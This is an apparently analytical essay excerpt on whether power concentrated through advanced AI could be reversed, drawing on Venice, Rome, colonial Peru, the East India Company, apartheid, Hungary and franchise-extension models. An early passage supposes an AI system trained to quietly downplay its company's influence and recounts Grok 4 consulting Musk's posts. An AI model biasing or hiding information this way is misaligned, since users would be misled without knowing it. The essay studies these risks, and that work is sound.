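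80,000 Hours left open how persuasive AI could become. Hackenburg and colleagues later found that AI systems persuaded people better than champion debaters did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations (*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, preprint, June 2026). This is strong evidence about single conversations, but a campaign to reassure voters about a power grab would be harder, because rival politicians and journalists would have persuasive AI too.

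There is less evidence on biased advisers. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering questions on contested subjects. They noticed because Grok displayed its searches. If a company instead trained its system to play down stories about the company's own influence, users would see only ordinary-looking answers. Comparing answers from several companies' systems could expose this, unless the companies all wanted to hide the same thing.

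## What history shows about lasting and reversed shifts of power

No ruler has had advanced AI, so the evidence on how long power stays concentrated comes from rulers who depended on other people. Some of these rulers and their successors kept power for centuries. Others lost it to a parliament, a mass movement or the voters. These cases show who could have reversed a shift of power and what stopped them, but they can't show what AI would do.

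### Venice closes its council

Medieval Venice had a parliament, the Great Council, that kept its ruler, the doge, in check. Long-distance trade constantly brought new families into it. Puga and Trefler (2014) traced this turnover in *International Trade and Institutional Change*, using 8,178 names from surviving membership lists. Of the 162 families with seats in the early 1260s, 47 had none thirty years later, while 50 new families had joined. A contract called the *colleganza* made it easier to rise. One Venetian put up the money, another sailed with the goods, and the two shared the profit, so even a man with no capital could get rich.

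Some of the old families wanted to stop this. Four motions to restrict membership failed between 1286 and 1296, but one passed in February 1297. Recent members could now keep their seats with only 12 votes from a smaller council of 40 men, which the old families controlled, while outsiders found it much harder to join. By 1323, a man could sit in the Great Council only if his father and grandfather had sat there.

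The closure cut the rate at which families lost their seats from 1.2 to 0.14 per cent a year. At those rates, a family's chance of keeping its seat for fifty years rose from about 54 to about 93 per cent.

People outside the council came close to reversing its closure by force. In 1300 a commoner named Boccono and 11 associates got into the council chamber while armed supporters waited in St Mark's Square. Somebody had overheard the plot, and the council executed all 12 that night. In 1310 a defector revealed plans for a larger uprising the evening before it began, and a storm kept its two columns from meeting. Puga and Trefler think the regime barely survived. They acknowledge that other historians attribute the 1310 revolt to personal grievances or clan rivalry, in which case the closure may have angered fewer people than it seems.

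The Great Council then created the secret Council of Ten to hunt down the rebels, and the Ten soon had their own police force. The Great Council had also been admitting the outsiders most able to lead a revolt. Of the 257 families with seats in 1323, 107 had held none just before the closure. In Puga and Trefler's model, the nobles need enough members to win a fight against everyone else. If one noble is worth four commoners in a fight, the nobles must make up a fifth of the population, because 20 nobles can then match 80 commoners. With that many members, they can safely take something from the rest.

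Venice's nobles also reserved the best trade for themselves. From the 1320s only they could bid for the state's galleys, which carried the silk and spices, and a law of 1324 barred merchants from shipping goods worth more than their assessed wealth. Commoners had taken part in 51 per cent of the surviving *colleganza* contracts from 1241 to 1261, but they took part in only one of the 34 that survive from 1324 to 1342. The papers of a single notary who worked before and after the law show a similar fall, so the change probably isn't an accident of which contracts survived. Commoners could no longer make the kind of fortune that had once brought families like theirs into the council.

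Venice still needed commoners, since every galley required a crew of more than 150. A crew that refused to sail might have won better pay. But to reopen the council, many crews would have had to act together, and the rich merchants who might have organised them now had seats on it. The closed council lasted until Napoleon's army ended the republic in 1797.

Trade had the opposite effect in England. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that Atlantic trade and changes in the land market enriched merchants and gentry enough to field armies that defeated the king. In their framework, wealth usually preserves the existing order, but a new technology or trade route can upset it by enriching other people. In Venice, the nobles secured the new wealth for themselves before newcomers could use it to challenge them.

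### Emperors fell, but Rome kept having them

The Roman Republic divided power among elected magistrates, most of whom served for one year. In 27 BC Octavian, who had defeated his last rival four years earlier, formally handed the state back to the Senate and people. They gave him the name Augustus and command of the provinces where most of the legions were. Romans still elected consuls, and formal power hardly changed that day, but Augustus held the actual power because he commanded and paid the army.

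The Roman Republic could at first be repaired after a general seized power. Sulla marched on Rome in 88 BC, later made himself dictator, and rewrote the constitution to weaken the tribunes, the officials who could veto measures on behalf of ordinary citizens. He then resigned, and by 70 BC politicians had restored the tribunes' powers. But generals continued to recruit poor men who depended on them for land when they left the army. When a group of senators murdered Julius Caesar in 44 BC, they removed a dictator but left his legions in place. His heirs took over those legions and killed hundreds of their opponents, including many people who might have known how to run a republic again.

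The Senate had its best chance to restore the Republic in AD 41, after officers of the Praetorian Guard, the emperor's bodyguard, killed Caligula. Senators met to discuss it, but meanwhile other guardsmen had found Caligula's uncle Claudius in the palace and proclaimed him emperor. According to the Roman biographer Suetonius, Claudius promised each of them 15,000 sesterces. The guardsmen also had their jobs to protect, since a republic would have had no emperor to guard. The troops who had sided with the Senate soon went over to Claudius. The historian Josephus adds that ordinary people wanted an emperor to protect them from the senators' greed. If he is right, many Romans did not think the Republic had given them much power.

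Joseph Saleh's *Statistical Reliability Analysis for a Most Dangerous Occupation* (2019) reports that 43 of the 69 Roman emperors up to AD 395 died violently. None of those deaths restored the Republic. The assassins usually wanted a different emperor, and the winner depended more on soldiers than on voters.

The passing of generations also helped the emperors. MacAskill's essay for Forethought lists the arrival of new generations among the things that have limited rulers, who could not decide what their successors would value. But in Rome it also meant that the Republic's supporters died out. Writing later about Augustus's death in AD 14, the historian Tacitus asked how many people were left who had seen the Republic.

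### Peru and the mita

In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa. The empire had just been through a civil war and probably an epidemic, and many of its subject peoples joined the Spaniards against it. The Incas could still have driven the invaders out. In 1536 Manco Inca besieged the Spaniards in Cusco with tens of thousands of soldiers, but failed to take the city. His successors held out in the mountains until 1572, but by then they had largely lost the means to win. The historian Noble David Cook estimated that Peru's indigenous population fell from about nine million in 1520 to about 600,000 a century later, mainly because of disease.

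The Spaniards needed the people they had conquered to mine silver, but this gave the miners little say. From 1573, the colonial government's forced labour system, the mita, required more than 200 communities to keep a seventh of their adult men working in the mines. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell, 2010) describes how the government made local indigenous leaders deliver the men or pay for replacements in silver. A man who ran away lost his land and his community, and faced severe punishment if caught. A mass refusal would have badly hurt Spain, but the system penalised any man or village leader who refused alone.

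Spain abolished the mita in 1812. To find out whether it still affects people, Dell compared districts just inside its old boundary with districts just outside. She used only a stretch of the Andes where the two sides had similar altitudes and ethnic make-up and had paid similar taxes before 1573, so the mita is the most likely cause of later differences. In 2001, households on the mita side consumed about 25 per cent less, and their children were about 6 percentage points more likely to have stunted growth.

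Part of the explanation is that the colonial government kept large estates out of the mita districts, because estate owners competed with the mines for workers. In the exempt districts, estate owners had secure property rights and enough influence to get roads built, and those roads are still there. Villagers in the mita districts held land in common. After independence, Peru abolished communal landholding without giving peasants enforceable titles, and outsiders took much of the land. Paved roads now reach 40 per cent of the exempt districts but only 18 per cent of the former mita districts.

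The estimate comes from a fairly small survey. Agüero and Campanario (2023), in *The Influence of Colonial Institutions during Economic Booms and Distributional Policies*, repeated the comparison with data up to 2019, covering 25 times as many households near the boundary. Everyone had become richer, but the gap was still about 30 per cent. Government cash payments to poor families had narrowed it a little, from 34 to 29 per cent of income. The difference in poverty had vanished among the poorest households, and there was no significant income gap among households whose head was born after 1989. This last finding may not hold up, since few people that young head a household. If it does, a fairly ordinary welfare programme did more to undo the mita's effects than the two centuries that had passed since the mita ended.

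Both sides of the boundary were in conquered territory, so the 25 per cent figure measures only the effect the mita had on top of the conquest. The effect of the conquest itself could be much larger, but nobody can measure it this way because Spain left no comparable part of the Inca Empire unconquered. After independence in the 1820s, power passed mainly to the descendants of Spanish settlers rather than back to the people Spain had conquered.

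### A company that ruled on a licence

The English East India Company began as a trading firm in 1600. In 1765 the Mughal emperor, whom it had defeated in battle, gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. By the early 1800s it had more than 200,000 soldiers, a larger force than the British army had kept in peacetime a few years earlier. The British Parliament later took back the power the company had gained, despite the size of its army.

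The East India Company ran out of money in 1772 and asked the government for a loan, which gave Parliament an opportunity to intervene. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and in 1773 passed an act that began to regulate how the Company governed. A 1784 act put the Company's political decisions under a board of ministers. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly on most trade with India in 1813 and its remaining monopoly, on trade with China, in 1833. After the Indian revolt of 1857, the Crown took over the Company's territories and army, and the Company ceased to exist in 1874.

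Parliament could do this because the Company never became independent of Britain. Its directors, shareholders and creditors lived there, and its army was six months away by sea, too far to threaten London. Its charter also expired every twenty years, and each time the Company had to ask Parliament for a new one, the merchants it kept out of the trade lobbied for a share. A company that trains AI systems is in a similar position if a government can reach its data centres, bank accounts and executives.

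But it took 85 years from the first act to the end of Company rule. Many MPs owned Company shares, and an attempt in 1783 to bring the Company firmly under parliamentary control failed in the House of Lords and brought down the government. For Indians, the reversal mostly replaced one set of rulers in London with another, who stayed in power until 1947.

### Apartheid and the workers it needed

South Africa's National Party came to power in 1948 and turned existing discrimination into a comprehensive system, apartheid. The Black majority could not vote for the national parliament. The government wanted Black people to work in white areas but not to live there permanently, so it made them carry passes and assigned them citizenship of poor rural "homelands". Mines could operate with migrants on short contracts, but modern factories needed skilled workers who stayed, and there were too few white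 people to fill those jobs.

The workers had always been necessary, but they gained leverage only when they could organise. In early 1973 tens of thousands went on strike around Durban, although Black workers had almost no legal right to strike. In 1979 the government legalised Black trade unions, partly in the hope of controlling them, but the unions grew quickly and joined the political struggle. About 300,000 miners struck for three weeks in 1987. The companies dismissed tens of thousands of them and refused to give way on pay, but investors could see that such strikes would continue as long as apartheid lasted.

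Elisabeth Jean Wood argues in *Forging Democracy from Below* (2000) that white business owners in South Africa had profited from cheap labour, but years of strikes, riots and falling investment made a settlement look more profitable. In 1985 the head of Anglo American, the country's largest company, went to Zambia with other businessmen to meet the leaders of the banned African National Congress (ANC), and foreign banks stopped renewing their loans to South Africa. President F. W. de Klerk legalised the ANC in February 1990, and in 1992 about 69 per cent of white voters supported his negotiations with it. The ANC won the first election open to everyone, in April 1994.

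The end of apartheid in South Africa is probably the clearest case of a majority regaining power because a minority needed its work. It is hard to say how much the need for labour contributed, since sanctions, revolt in the townships and the end of the Cold War all came within a few years. The last of these made it easier for white politicians to believe that an ANC government would not be a Soviet ally.

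The terms also mattered, because the negotiators made C smaller in the inequality p × L > C by letting white South Africans keep their property when they gave up control of the government. Aroop Chatterjee, Léo Czajka and Amory Gethin estimated in 2020 that the richest tenth of South Africans owned 86 per cent of the country's wealth, and found no sign that wealth had become less concentrated since apartheid. The majority gained formal power and a good deal of actual power, but much of the economic power stayed with those who already held it.

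### Poland and Hungary

Most countries where democracy is eroding today still hold elections that the government can lose. After Poland's Law and Justice party won office in 2015, it took control of public television, the constitutional court and the body that nominates judges. Three opposition groups won 248 of the 460 seats in the October 2023 election, on a turnout of about 74 per cent, and then formed a government under Donald Tusk.

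That was enough to govern, but not to repair the courts. Overriding a president's veto takes three-fifths of the votes, or 276 if every member attends, and the president was an ally of Law and Justice. Tusk's supporters expected to replace him in 2025, but Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice backed, narrowly won. The previous government had also appointed more than 2,000 judges through the politicised nominating body. Removing them all would cast doubt on their past rulings, but leaving them in place would let the old government's influence last for decades.

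Hungary's shift of power seemed harder to reverse, because Viktor Orbán had changed much more. His party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in 2010 and used them to write a new constitution, redesign the electoral system and put allies in charge of most institutions that could have restrained him. He won three more elections. In April 2026 he lost to Péter Magyar's Tisza party, and PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026) reported that he conceded defeat after a record turnout of 79.5 per cent.

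According to Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026), Tisza won 53 per cent of the list vote and 141 of the 199 seats. A proportional system would have given it fewer than 110, short of the 133 it needed to change the constitution. OSW's *Elections in Hungary* (2026) attributes the extra seats to rules that reward the winning party. Fidesz designed these rules when it expected to win. They kept Orbán secure while he was ahead, but in 2026 they gave Tisza enough seats to dismantle his system.

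This was possible partly because Orbán still needed votes to stay in power. It also helped that Magyar was a former insider who had broken with Fidesz in 2024, so voters could not easily dismiss him as one of the old opposition. The European Union had frozen billions of euros over corruption and the rule of law, which hurt the economy and let Magyar promise to get the money released.

Magyar's government has moved much faster than Tusk's. *Verfassungsänderung in Ungarn* (Bayer, 2026) describes an eight-year limit for prime ministers that counts Orbán's past years and will also apply to Magyar. In July parliament passed an amendment by 139 votes to 6, with Fidesz absent. It ended President Tamás Sulyok's term, limited members of parliament to twelve years, and set a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges, according to Dawn's *Hungary's parliament okays amendment to oust president*.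 Sulyok signed it himself, Lidovky.cz reported in *Maďarský prezident podepsal svůj konec ve funkci* (2026). By the autumn the government had also taken back assets with a book value of 1.28 trillion forints from sixteen foundations, according to ČT24's *Magyarova očista přináší první výsledky, ale i nové otázky*.

It is still unclear whether this restores limits on power or only changes who holds it. In a document for the Venice Commission, a European panel of constitutional lawyers, Fidesz complained that the amendment permanently bars experienced members from standing and cut short the terms of five constitutional judges (Origo's *Súlyos alkotmányossági aggályokat fogalmazott meg a Fidesz a Tisza-kormány intézkedései miatt* (2026) summarises it). Fidesz has an obvious interest in objecting, but Human Rights Watch also thought the changes recalled the Fidesz era, according to ProTV's *Parlamentul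 ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării*. András Baka, a former head of the supreme court whom Orbán's government removed before his term ended, defended the changes on the condition that they lead to a new constitutional order.

A useful test is whether a change makes the new government easier or harder to remove. The amendment reduces the number of laws that require a two-thirds majority, so a later government with an ordinary majority could undo more of what Magyar does. His own term limit also makes him easier to remove. The ban on long-serving members makes his government harder to remove, at least at first, because it keeps several of his most experienced opponents out of the next election. The new constitution will matter more than any of these changes. Magyar expected the drafting to take at least a year and wanted a body above party politics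 to oversee it, according to Világgazdaság's *Magyar Péter bejelentette* (2026). Sputnik's *Hungarian Government Launching Process to Develop New Constitution* (2026), from the Russian state news agency, reported in December that he was only then about to present the bill to start the process.

### How often regimes fall and democracies recover

Judging how common reversals are takes more than a handful of cases. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz compiled a list of the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 for *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014). They count a regime as continuing as long as the same group chooses the leaders and the main policies, so a regime can outlive several dictators. In *Authoritarianism* (2018), Frantz uses these data to give rough average lifespans for three types of regime: military regimes, which a group of officers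 runs; personalist regimes, in which one leader has escaped the control of both army and party; and dominant-party regimes, in which a party controls careers and policy.

| Type of regime | Average life | Chance of lasting 50 years | Chance of 50 years without democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 7 years | under 0.1% | 2–3% |
| Personalist | 11 years | 1% | 10% |
| Dominant-party | 26 years | 14% | 38% |

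The two right-hand columns are illustrative and assume a constant hazard rate of one divided by the average life. The last column also uses Geddes, Wright and Frantz's finding that about half of all regime changes replace one autocracy with another, and assumes that the new autocracy is the same type. Under these assumptions, a country under personalist rule is about ten times as likely to go fifty years without democracy as its regime is to survive that long. Counting fallen regimes therefore makes power look much easier to win back than it is.

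A seizure of power with AI would probably produce a personalist regime, which on this record would not last long. But party regimes last longer partly because a party gives a dictator reliable staff and a way to settle who comes next. AI systems might provide both, so the 26-year average for party regimes could be the better estimate of how long such a regime would last.

Democracies that are only eroding seem to recover more often. V-Dem, a research institute, asks experts to assess countries' institutions and combines their answers into a democracy score between 0 and 1. Marina Nord and colleagues used these scores in *When Autocratization Is Reversed* (2025) to identify 102 "U-turns" between 1900 and 2023, each a substantial fall in democracy soon followed by a substantial rise. About half of all declines became U-turns, and nearly three-quarters did in the last thirty years. In 90 per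 cent of U-turns, democracy returned to or exceeded its earlier level.

In the study of 96 episodes of backsliding that Harvard Magazine cited, nearly 70 per cent of countries ended up under authoritarian rule. That result and the finding by Nord and colleagues can both be true, because a country may become a dictatorship and then recover. Nord and colleagues also count declines that began in dictatorships, and recoveries that foreign armies imposed or that rulers allowed for their own reasons, so not all 102 recoveries were won by the public's own efforts.

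Other political scientists doubt the scores themselves. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at measures that need less judgement, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline in the previous decade. They suggest that experts may have become more pessimistic. If so, some U-turns might partly reflect experts' relief that a leader they disliked had gone. V-Dem's researchers replied that a government can make itself harder to vote out while still holding elections, for example by controlling television, and that only expert judgement can detect this. Hungary partly supports both views. Orbán's defeat shows that the elections were real, but defeating him took four attempts, a defector from his own side and a record turnout.

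Matías Bianchi, Nic Cheeseman and Jennifer Cyr found in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025) that democracy deteriorated again within a few years in most of the recent recoveries they examined. The same could happen in Poland if the government loses the next election before it has repaired the courts. The high rate of U-turns is therefore good evidence that people can vote out a government that is weakening democracy, but much weaker evidence that they can make the recovery last.

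### Why some shifts lasted

An assessor at the time would have asked similar questions about each of these shifts. Did the people who wanted a reversal still have something the people in power needed? Did anyone outside put pressure on those in power? Were those in power divided? The answers below involve a good deal of judgement.

| Shift | What those who wanted a reversal had | Outside pressure | Divisions among those in power | How long it lasted |
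|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venice's closed council | Work as sailors and craftsmen | Rival states with no interest in commoners' rights | Few after the council let likely leaders in | About 500 years |
| Emperors in Rome | Little that the army could not replace | No equal rival | Frequent, over who should be emperor | About 500 years in the west |
| Spanish rule in Peru | Labour, which Spain took by force | Little until the 1800s | Civil wars among the conquerors | Nearly 300 years |
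| East India Company rule | Parliament's control of the charter and loans | Indian revolt in 1857 | Excluded merchants and many MPs against the Company | 93 years |
| Apartheid | Labour, which unions could withhold | Sanctions and foreign banks | Business leaders, then the president | 46 years |
| Law and Justice in Poland | Votes | EU money | Strong rival parties | 8 years |
| Fidesz in Hungary | Votes | EU money | A former insider led the opposition | 16 years |

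Workers were necessary both in shifts of power that lasted and in shifts that were reversed. Venetian sailors and Andean miners were as necessary as South African miners, but the South Africans had unions, which let them refuse work as a group, and business leaders who could raise their losses with the government. In Peru, the colonial government used village leaders to collect workers, which made the people best placed to organise a refusal responsible for preventing it.

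Divisions among the powerful seem to help ordinary people mainly when one side can win by turning to them. Péter Magyar needed millions of Hungarian voters, and South African businessmen needed a workforce that would come back to work. The conquerors of Peru fought one another for years, and Roman generals did so for centuries, but these conflicts did nothing for the public because neither side needed its support. A Roman general who wanted to be emperor needed legions. Divisions at the top therefore do not distinguish the shifts of power that lasted from those that were reversed.

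There is reason to worry about advanced AI even if the people who control it turn against each other. Two factions in an AI company or a government might compete for chips, data centres and the loyalty of AI systems, much as Roman generals competed for legions. The public would benefit only if winning still depended on elections or on work that only people could do.

Outside pressure worked best when the outsider controlled something specific, such as a charter, a loan or a fund. Even then, people inside the country had to act on it. The EU withheld money from Hungary for more than three years before voters removed Orbán.

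### How far the comparison can go

Three of these shifts lasted a very long time and four ended sooner, but we can't use that ratio to estimate how often shifts of power last, because these cases are well known for how they turned out. Most medieval councils that tried to close their membership and failed have been forgotten. Hindsight also makes outcomes look more certain than they were. If nobody had overheard Boccono's plot, or the weather had been better in June 1310, historians might cite Venice as an example of merchants defeating an oligarchy.

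Whether a shift of power counts as lasting or reversed also depends on the period used to judge it. Parliament brought the East India Company under control, but an Indian born in Bengal in 1765 would probably have lived and died under its rule. If lasting means surviving for fifty years, Company rule lasted. Apartheid nearly lasted that long, and many of the people who lived under it never voted.

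It is often easier to date the end of a regime than a change in who has power. Power in India passed from the East India Company's shareholders to British ministers, and in Peru from Spain to the settlers' descendants, without most people gaining much say. Reversals can also fail later, as when Black Americans in the South lost the political power they had gained during Reconstruction. A study that counted only the fall of governments would record all three cases as successful reversals.

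Every one of these rulers needed people to carry out their orders, which is the biggest difference from a future with advanced AI. The Council of Ten relied on informers, Augustus on legionaries, and the apartheid government on police officers as well as miners. Even the regimes that lasted for centuries had to share their gains with some of these people. Venice admitted 107 families, and Claudius paid the guard. These groups could turn on their rulers, and in Rome they often did.

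Reversing a shift of power would therefore probably be harder after advanced AI than history suggests, although how much harder depends on whether AI replaces the people who carry out orders. Before then, people may be able to do more than history suggests. Venetian commoners and Andean villagers had none of the national elections, legal trade unions or newspapers that citizens had in Poland and Hungary, where the two quickest reversals happened.

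## Whether rules made now can bind those who no longer need the public

Hungarians could remove Viktor Orbán in 2026 because their country still held elections that he could lose. If he had cancelled them, he would have lost EU money and perhaps the obedience of his own police. A ruler with automated police and a secure income from AI companies might lose much less by cancelling elections. Whether early rules could bind that ruler depends largely on whose money or cooperation the ruler would lose by breaking them.

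### Why elites gave people the vote

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Acemoglu and Robinson asked why the rich who ran nineteenth-century European countries let poorer people vote, when the new voters would probably tax them. They argue that poorer people would not have believed a promise of future redistribution unless they also got the vote.

Suppose a bad harvest brings rioters to the gates of the big estates. The landowners could offer them money, but after a good harvest most of the rioters will be back at work and the landowners will be able to stop paying. The rioters know this, so a promise of payments in later years is worth little to them. The vote is worth more because it gives them a say over next year's taxes even if nobody is rioting by then.

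In the model, a revolt is possible only in some years, when it always succeeds but destroys part of the country's wealth. The elite sees whether a revolt is possible, then either extends the vote or sets the taxes itself. The poor then decide whether to revolt. Once the poor have the vote, they are the majority and set the taxes in every later year.

Suppose a transfer is worth 1 a year to the poor, and they value each year's transfer at 0.9 of the previous year's (economists call 0.9 the discount factor). A permanent transfer is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, or 10 in total. If the elite pays only in years when a revolt is possible, and q is the chance of such a year, this year's payment is worth 1 and the later ones together are worth 9q. A revolt is worth 5 to the poor.

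| | Revolt possible one year in five (q = 0.2) | Revolt possible four years in five (q = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Payments only under threat | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| The vote | 10 | 10 |
| A revolt | 5 | 5 |
| Elite's cheapest way to prevent a revolt | The vote | Payments |

People who can seldom threaten the elite therefore get the vote, while people who can threaten it often get money. The switch comes at q = 4/9, or about 44 per cent. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe, got a welfare state from Bismarck, while Britain and France extended the vote. (German men over 25 could vote after 1870, but for a parliament that could not appoint ministers.)

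The original result was too simple, and Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) published a correction. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment in the Journal of Politics, says the correction concerns the proposition about when elites extend the vote. The example has a gap here too, because it ignores stalling. If everyone expects the elite to extend the vote the next time a revolt is possible, the elite can offer one year's payment now and wait. When q is 0.2, that payment and the prospect of the vote are together worth about 7.4 to the poor, so they would rather wait than revolt. But if the elite stalls every time, the prospect disappears and the offer is worth only 2.8 again. The elite can delay for a while, but it risks misjudging how long people will put up with it.

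An elite that expected AI to end the threat would have even more reason to stall. It would give up very little by promising to discuss the ownership of AI companies after the next election, and by then the public might have less to bargain with.

### When the threat ends for good

Suppose this is the last year when a revolt is possible. Payments made under threat of revolt are now worth only 1. The vote is still worth 10 if nobody can repeal it, but if the elite can repeal it next year without losing anything, it is also worth only 1.

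| Chance each year that the elite repeals the vote | What the vote is worth |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 |
| 5% | 6.9 |
| 11% | 5.0 |
| 50% | 1.8 |
| Certain | 1 |

People who could get 5 from a revolt should accept the vote as a settlement only if they expect the yearly chance of repeal to stay at about 11 per cent or less.

The elite will repeal the vote if repeal costs less than it saves. If each transfer costs the elite as much as it is worth to the poor, repeal saves the elite 10. The vote is safe while strikes, foreign sanctions and mutinous soldiers would make repeal cost 12, but not if automation cuts that cost to 3, even if the constitution stays the same.

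Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the elite cannot take the vote back. In a footnote they accept that coups happen, but argue that excluding people becomes relatively hard once they can vote and have formed parties. An early version of Aidt and Jensen's study of European suffrage, *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2011), also describes voting rights as hard to take back. In Britain, each extension of the vote lasted. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, but new restrictions in 1850 took it away from 2.8 million of them, and Louis Napoleon seized power the following year. Between the world wars, democracy also collapsed in Italy, Germany, Austria, Spain and Portugal.

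More importantly, repealing the vote is hard partly because parties can call strikes and soldiers can refuse orders. If advanced AI would weaken both, anyone who assumes the vote is permanent is already assuming much of what the fourth step has to show.

The example also suggests a mistake a strong public could make. Workers who can threaten a revolt in four years out of five might accept payments, which they value at 8.2 because they expect to keep being able to threaten one. If AI ends the threat after five years, the payments are worth only about 3.5, which is less than a revolt. If the workers had known this, they would have held out for something permanent. Voters today could similarly settle for generous payments out of AI profits and put off deciding who controls the companies.

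People who give up power face a commitment problem too. Reformers may offer to compensate an elite for stepping aside but have no reason to pay once it has done so, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024), on the prize that Acemoglu and Robinson shared with Simon Johnson. The owners of an AI company might likewise refuse to share control because they fear that voters would later take everything. South Africa's negotiators eased a similar fear by letting white people keep their property.

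### Was it fear of revolution?

If elites extended the vote for reasons other than fear of revolution, the vote might also survive without that fear. Some of the best evidence that fear moved them is Aidt and Jensen's finding that revolutions abroad were associated with suffrage reform at home. The 2014 version of their paper, *Workers of the World, Unite!*, also links each extra revolution to a two-percentage-point increase in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries. Unmeasured differences between countries could explain some of this link, but they would have to matter 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as the measured ones to explain all of it.

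In an article for Democratic Audit, Aidt, Jensen and two co-authors add evidence from Britain and Africa that riots can lead to democratic reform. After English farm workers burned ricks and smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830, nearby constituencies became more likely to elect reformers in 1831. The article estimates that without the riots, reformers would have lacked the majority to pass the Great Reform Act. In sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007, riots that followed droughts raised the chance of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points.

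The economist Roger Congleton objects that governments nearly always passed such reforms through existing constitutional procedures, and that many large demonstrations achieved nothing. The first point is weak, because a government that reforms to avoid a revolution would naturally use the ordinary procedures. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1831 bill, said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The second point is stronger, but Aidt and Jensen's own model could explain it, because governments in the model can also respond by sending in troops.

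In their model, the elite chooses reform over repression only if putting down a revolt would cost it more than democracy would over all later years. If democracy costs the elite 1 a year, with the same discount factor as before, the total is 10. An elite that would lose 15 by sending in the army extends the vote. If machines could do the same job for 6, it would use them instead. By making repression cheaper, AI could therefore weaken the public's bargaining position even before it replaced most workers.

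Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, explain the British reforms without relying on a threat of revolution. Suppose a politician has £1 million and needs a majority of 1,000 voters. He can give 501 of them about £2,000 each. With 100,000 voters, he could give each member of a majority only about £20, and he would probably win more votes by building a sewer. Members of the elite who weren't receiving the payments would gain from the shift to public works, and if they were a majority of the elite, they would vote to extend the suffrage.

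British cities badly needed sewers in the 1830s, when life expectancy in large provincial cities was only 29 years and cholera spread from poor districts to rich ones. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17 per cent in 1790 to 41 per cent in 1890, and much of the increase went on water, drains and paved roads. Spending on poor relief, which ought to have risen if elites were buying off the poor, fell from a peak of 2 per cent of GDP in 1820 to under 1 per cent for most of the rest of the century.

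Acemoglu and Robinson can cite the later rise in taxes, from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent in 1927, though a world war contributed to it. Lizzeri and Persico say their explanation complements the one based on the threat of revolution, and this seems right. Theirs fits the reform of 1832, which mostly gave the vote to the middle class, better than the reforms of 1867 and 1884, which gave it to workers.

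If Lizzeri and Persico are even partly right, a rule can outlast the public's leverage because some powerful people want the rule kept. The owners of four rival AI companies might each prefer a government that answers to voters to one that answers to a competitor. But they would have to see the danger of a competitor controlling the government in time, and each would be tempted to capture it first. They would also depend less on public services than Victorian merchants did, since a billionaire can avoid most of a city's problems more easily than a merchant could avoid cholera.

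Treisman argues in *Democracy by Mistake* (2020) that rulers often lose power through errors they make while trying to keep it. This is less encouraging for anyone who hopes to design a bargain. Good AI advisers might also help rulers make fewer of these errors.

### The vote in the American South

The Fifteenth Amendment to the United States Constitution, which took effect in 1870, forbids states to deny anyone the vote because of race. For a few years, federal troops helped enforce it. During Reconstruction, more than 90 per cent of Mississippi's Black men of voting age were registered, according to the Constitutional Rights Foundation. In 1877, President Rutherford Hayes withdrew the troops as part of a deal with southern politicians.

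The Fifteenth Amendment was never repealed, but southern states got round it with rules that did not mention race, such as poll taxes and literacy tests. In Mississippi a clerk could ask a Black applicant to interpret a complicated passage of the state constitution and a white applicant to explain a simple sentence. When new rules in Louisiana turned out to keep white people from voting too, officials changed them, according to Democracy Docket's *How Louisiana Disenfranchised Black Voters for Over a Century*.

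The table gives Black registration in both states. The Louisiana figures for 1896 and 1904 come from the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *One Vote Less*, and those for 1966 come from the Voter Education Project's *Negro-White Voter Registration in the South* (1966).

| | Before the new restrictions | After them | Summer 1966 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | Over 90% during Reconstruction | Under 6% in 1892 | 32.9% |
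| Louisiana | Over 130,000 people in 1896 | 1,342 people in 1904 | 242,130 people (47.1%) |

The early percentages count only men, because women could not yet vote. In *De Jure and de Facto Determinants of Power*, Bertocchi and Dimico (2012) found that the legal restrictions reduced Black registration in Mississippi's counties in 1896. But armed groups had been keeping Black Mississippians from the polls since the mid-1870s, so the law partly completed an exclusion that had begun with violence.

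Black citizens also went to court. In 1903 Jackson Giles asked the Supreme Court to make Alabama register him and thousands of others to vote. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes replied for the majority that if white Alabamians really were conspiring to keep Black people from voting, a court order to put names on a list would not stop them. He said Giles should seek help from the legislature or the president, but Congress and the president had little wish to give it.

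Acemoglu and Robinson, in *The Persistence and Change of Institutions in the Americas* (2008), attribute the planters' success to the land they had kept. In the Alabama counties they describe, 18 of the 25 largest landowners in 1870 came from families that had belonged to the elite in 1860. About 40,000 freed people had settled on confiscated coastal land in 1865, but President Andrew Johnson returned most of it to its former owners. Congressman George Washington Julian asked what good abolishing slavery would do "if the old agricultural basis of aristocratic power shall remain".

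The planters lost formal power when their former slaves got the vote, so they worked harder to secure actual power. They won over officials of the Freedmen's Bureau, the federal agency meant to protect freed people, and used the Ku Klux Klan to keep workers on the plantations. Acemoglu and Robinson's *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008) calls the possible result a captured democracy, in which elections continue but economic policy still favours the elite. A small elite can organise more easily than the majority, and it has more reason to do so when the majority gains the vote. In their model, this extra effort can completely cancel the effect of the vote.

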